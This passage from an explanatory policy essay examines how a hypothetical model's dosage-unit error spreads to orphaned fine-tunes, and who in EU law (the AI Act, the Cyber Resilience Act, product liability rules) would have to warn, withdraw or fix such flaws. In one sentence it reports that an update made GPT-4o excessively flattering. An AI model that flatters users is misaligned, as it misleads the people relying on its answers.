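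Software suppliers deal with false alarms by publishing a statement that a product contains a flawed component but is not affected. An orphaned derivative has no publisher to do this. Tarn could instead attach a few hundred dosage questions and their correct answers to the alert. The hospital could then use them to check for itself whether Tarn-Clinic is affected. Only comparing weights or improving the records would help with undeclared derivatives.

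### Licences that ask users to update

A licence can apply to people the developer has never met, and two well-known ones have asked users to keep up with new versions. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5, requires users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". Google's first Gemma terms, from February 2024, contained a similar duty.

CreativeML Open RAIL++-M, released with Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, dropped the requirement that users adopt model updates. Google's revised Gemma terms also dropped it, though they still provide for Google to update the models. People who hold a model under the older OpenRAIL-M text still formally have that duty.

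OpenRAIL-M's update clause would not do much for derivatives. The licence defines "the Model" separately from "Derivatives of the Model", so the natural reading is that users of Stable Diffusion should move to a newer Stable Diffusion. The clause does not require the publisher of a fine-tune to make it again. Anyone who redistributes the model or a derivative must pass on the licence's list of forbidden uses, but the update clause is not on that list, and publishers may set different terms for their own modifications.

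The latest version of a model is also not necessarily a corrected one, as the runaway answers in the updated Phi-4 showed. A vague duty to make reasonable efforts does not help a hospital that has pinned a tested version decide when a correction is important enough to repeat the tests.

Licences also change between parent and child models. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the licence differed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. They then looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences in which as many changes as possible went from an earlier licence to a later one. The ordering they found fits 84% of the changes, whereas the best ordering would fit little more than half if the changes were random. Gemma's licence comes first and OpenRAIL-M fifth. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 tend to come later, and models derived from Gemma switch most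 often to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

If 15% of publishers changed the licence at each step, independently of one another, about 61% of models three steps down would still have the original one. A clause could therefore survive in most models of a family that is only a few steps deep. But publishers mainly drop restrictive licences, the only kind likely to contain a duty to update.

The researchers counted the licences that publishers declared. Some publishers may have picked Apache 2.0 from a menu without thinking about the parent model, and a wrong label does not cancel the parent's terms. Gemma's licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, but a user who sees only the Apache label has no reason to look for it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. That seems right, since a developer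 would have to find and sue thousands of volunteers to enforce its terms.

### When a fine-tune counts as a new model in EU law

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on these questions. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The duties for such models began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

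Most duties under the EU's AI Act fall on the provider, the person or company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the Commission's view of when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

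A common rule of thumb shows how high this threshold is. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token of text:

computation ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose Tarn's eight billion weights were trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. If the student trained Tarn-Clinic on 10,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, the fine-tuning took about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.0002% of the original training. The student would have needed about five trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Quantizing a model or averaging two models normally involves no training.

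Nearly every fine-tune on a hub falls below this threshold. Even a company that crosses it has to document only its own changes and the new training data, so it would not have to document a flaw inherited from the base model.

There is another reason the student probably has no duties. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, according to the page *Article 93 Power to request measures* in *Springlex*, an unofficial edition of the Act. A student who shares a research project is unlikely to meet that definition, but a software firm that gives away an adapter to attract customers might.

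### What open-source developers still owe

Tarn-8B would count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, which normally include any model that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Its developer would have to keep technical documentation for the authorities. The developer would also have to tell companies that build the model into their products about its capabilities and limitations, and keep this information up to date for as long as the model is in use. The second duty is the closest the Act comes to a general duty to warn, because a known tendency to confuse units is a limitation.

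Open-source developers can be exempt from this duty if the licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely, the weights and details of the design are public, and the developer does not charge for it. Tarn would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, but the hospital would not learn about the microgram dosage error from either. The reason for the exemption is that open models are considered transparent already. Anyone can inspect the weights, but they are unlikely to find the dosage error among eight billion numbers unless they already know to look for it.

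A developer can lose the exemption by making money from the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that this includes collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is used only for security and brings no commercial gain. Hugging Face lets publishers require users to share an email address before downloading a model, and a list of those addresses would be the simplest way to warn users later. Tarn could probably keep such a list for security warnings, but it would risk losing the exemption if its sales department used the same addresses.

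The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must assess risks and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office. People who fine-tuned the model will hear about an incident only if somebody passes the information on.

### Withdrawal and recall

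The Commission can also act against a model itself. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's official text, allows it to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can make the provider's promises binding. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. They can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

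The article applies to providers. If Tarn withdrew Tarn-8B at the Commission's request, the hobbyist and the student would not have to remove anything, because under the guidelines neither is a provider. The hub isn't a provider either, at least for models that other people upload.

Withdrawing an open model can reduce its use, but copies remain, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's models. When testers found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone who used the service. OpenAI could not undo the release of gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because its weights are open and it is downloaded more than three million times a month.

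A narrower rule comes closer to requiring corrections after release. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans AI systems intended to produce child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems that can foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

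According to the introduction to the amendment, a provider should take adequate corrective measures when people get around the safeguards. These measures have to be reasonable for the system, taking into account how the provider released it, "such as open-source releases". A company that runs an image generator on its own website can block the abuse the same day. The developer of a downloadable one could publish better safeguards but could not install them on anyone's computer, and the wording seems to allow for that. The ban is only days old, so it is still unclear how much a court would expect.

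Stricter duties will later apply to high-risk systems. Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider who learns that such a system does not meet the requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the organisations that use it. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If the hospital's letter system fell into either group, its supplier would have to deal with the microgram error no matter who had made Tarn-Clinic.

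### The Cyber Resilience Act and product liability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, also covers flaws that products inherit from their components. By its original timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

The regulation largely does not apply to volunteers, because it does not cover free and open-source software supplied without any commercial activity. According to its introduction, hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as making it available on the market, so a hub does not take on duties under the regulation just by hosting other people's files. Hugging Face may have duties for software it develops itself, such as Transformers.

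A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, must report it to whoever maintains that component and share any fix it has written. This is a sensible way to get repairs back to the source, but a report about an orphaned derivative goes to an account that nobody reads. The manufacturer still has to make its own product safe. Other users of Tarn-Clinic may never learn of the vulnerability unless the manufacturer also publishes the fix.

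The regulation may not cover weights on their own, because it defines software as computer code and a safetensors file contains only numbers. Once a company builds the file into a product, the regulation covers the whole product. Even then, it probably would not cover the microgram error, since the regulation, like the CVE system, is about weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

A separate EU directive on product liability covers compensation for harm. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive exempts people who supplied open-source software outside any commercial activity, but the supplier of a letter system may have to compensate a patient injured by a wrong dose, even if the defect came from a free model. This liability gives suppliers a strong reason to test the models they adopt.

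### Who should be responsible

Together, these rules place most duties on companies that sell finished products and almost none on those who hold the information needed to warn users. Tarn knows about the error and the hub has the best list of who inherited it, but neither has a clear legal duty to tell the hospital.

It is reasonable to demand a lot from deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, but duties on them work only if warnings reach them. Only the hospital and its supplier know that the model handles doses, and an error that matters there may never matter in Tarn-Contracts. Deployers can also pin a version, record its ancestors and run tests without the student's help. But they cannot test for every fault, and they are usually the last to hear about a new one. A small clinic that uses Tarn-Clinic through somebody else's app may not know the model's name.

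Tarn is well placed to issue those warnings because it has staff and knows which commits contain the error, what it changed and how to test for it. The usual objection is that a developer cannot control what strangers do with its weights, and that making it responsible for them would discourage open releases. That is a persuasive reason not to require a developer to repair thousands of derivatives, but a much weaker reason not to require it to publish what it knows. A machine-readable notice with the affected commits and a set of test questions would take a few days' work. Tarn should also keep the original weights available, or publish the difference between the original and fixed weights, so that other people can patch Tarn-Clinic. A small research group could reasonably owe less than a large company, even if its models are just as popular.

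A duty on publishers of derivatives to fix inherited flaws would mostly fail. Many are volunteers, and a law cannot make a former student return to an old project. Some publishers might delete their models to avoid the risk, or leave the base_model field empty so that nobody could connect the models to the flaw. It makes more sense to ask publishers to name the parent model and its exact revision at upload, while they are still involved. This takes a minute, the training software often has both details already, and the record would remain useful long after the publisher had left.

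The hub can still warn users after a publisher disappears. Hugging Face already has the recorded family trees and controls both the model pages and the download software. If it received a notice from Tarn, it could display the notice on the page of every recorded descendant and print it when a program requested one of those models, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest for models that fail a security scan. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires the company to let people report illegal content, but a model that gets a unit wrong is not illegal.

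Hubs can also fairly object that Hugging Face, with more than three million models, cannot investigate every complaint, and that a mistaken warning could ruin a small publisher's work. Hugging Face's record on takedowns is uneven. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey quoted by Stokel-Walker, distinguishes what determined criminals can do for themselves from unrestricted distribution to everyone, in reply to the argument that people can remove safeguards or find copies elsewhere anyway. The same reasoning applies to flaws, because a warning on the hub would still reach a great many people even though it would miss private copies.

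Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face makes the hub's discretion more sensitive, because Nvidia would decide how prominently to display warnings about its own models and those of its competitors. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models, according to Huang. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control over a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The companies still aim to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), and have said that the platform will stay independent.

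Both concerns would ease if the hub's only duty were to pass on every notice that a base model's developer issued in a standard form. The hub would not have to judge which flaws were serious, and it could not treat Nvidia's models differently from Tarn's. Somebody independent would still need to assess outsiders' reports of faults that a developer denies.
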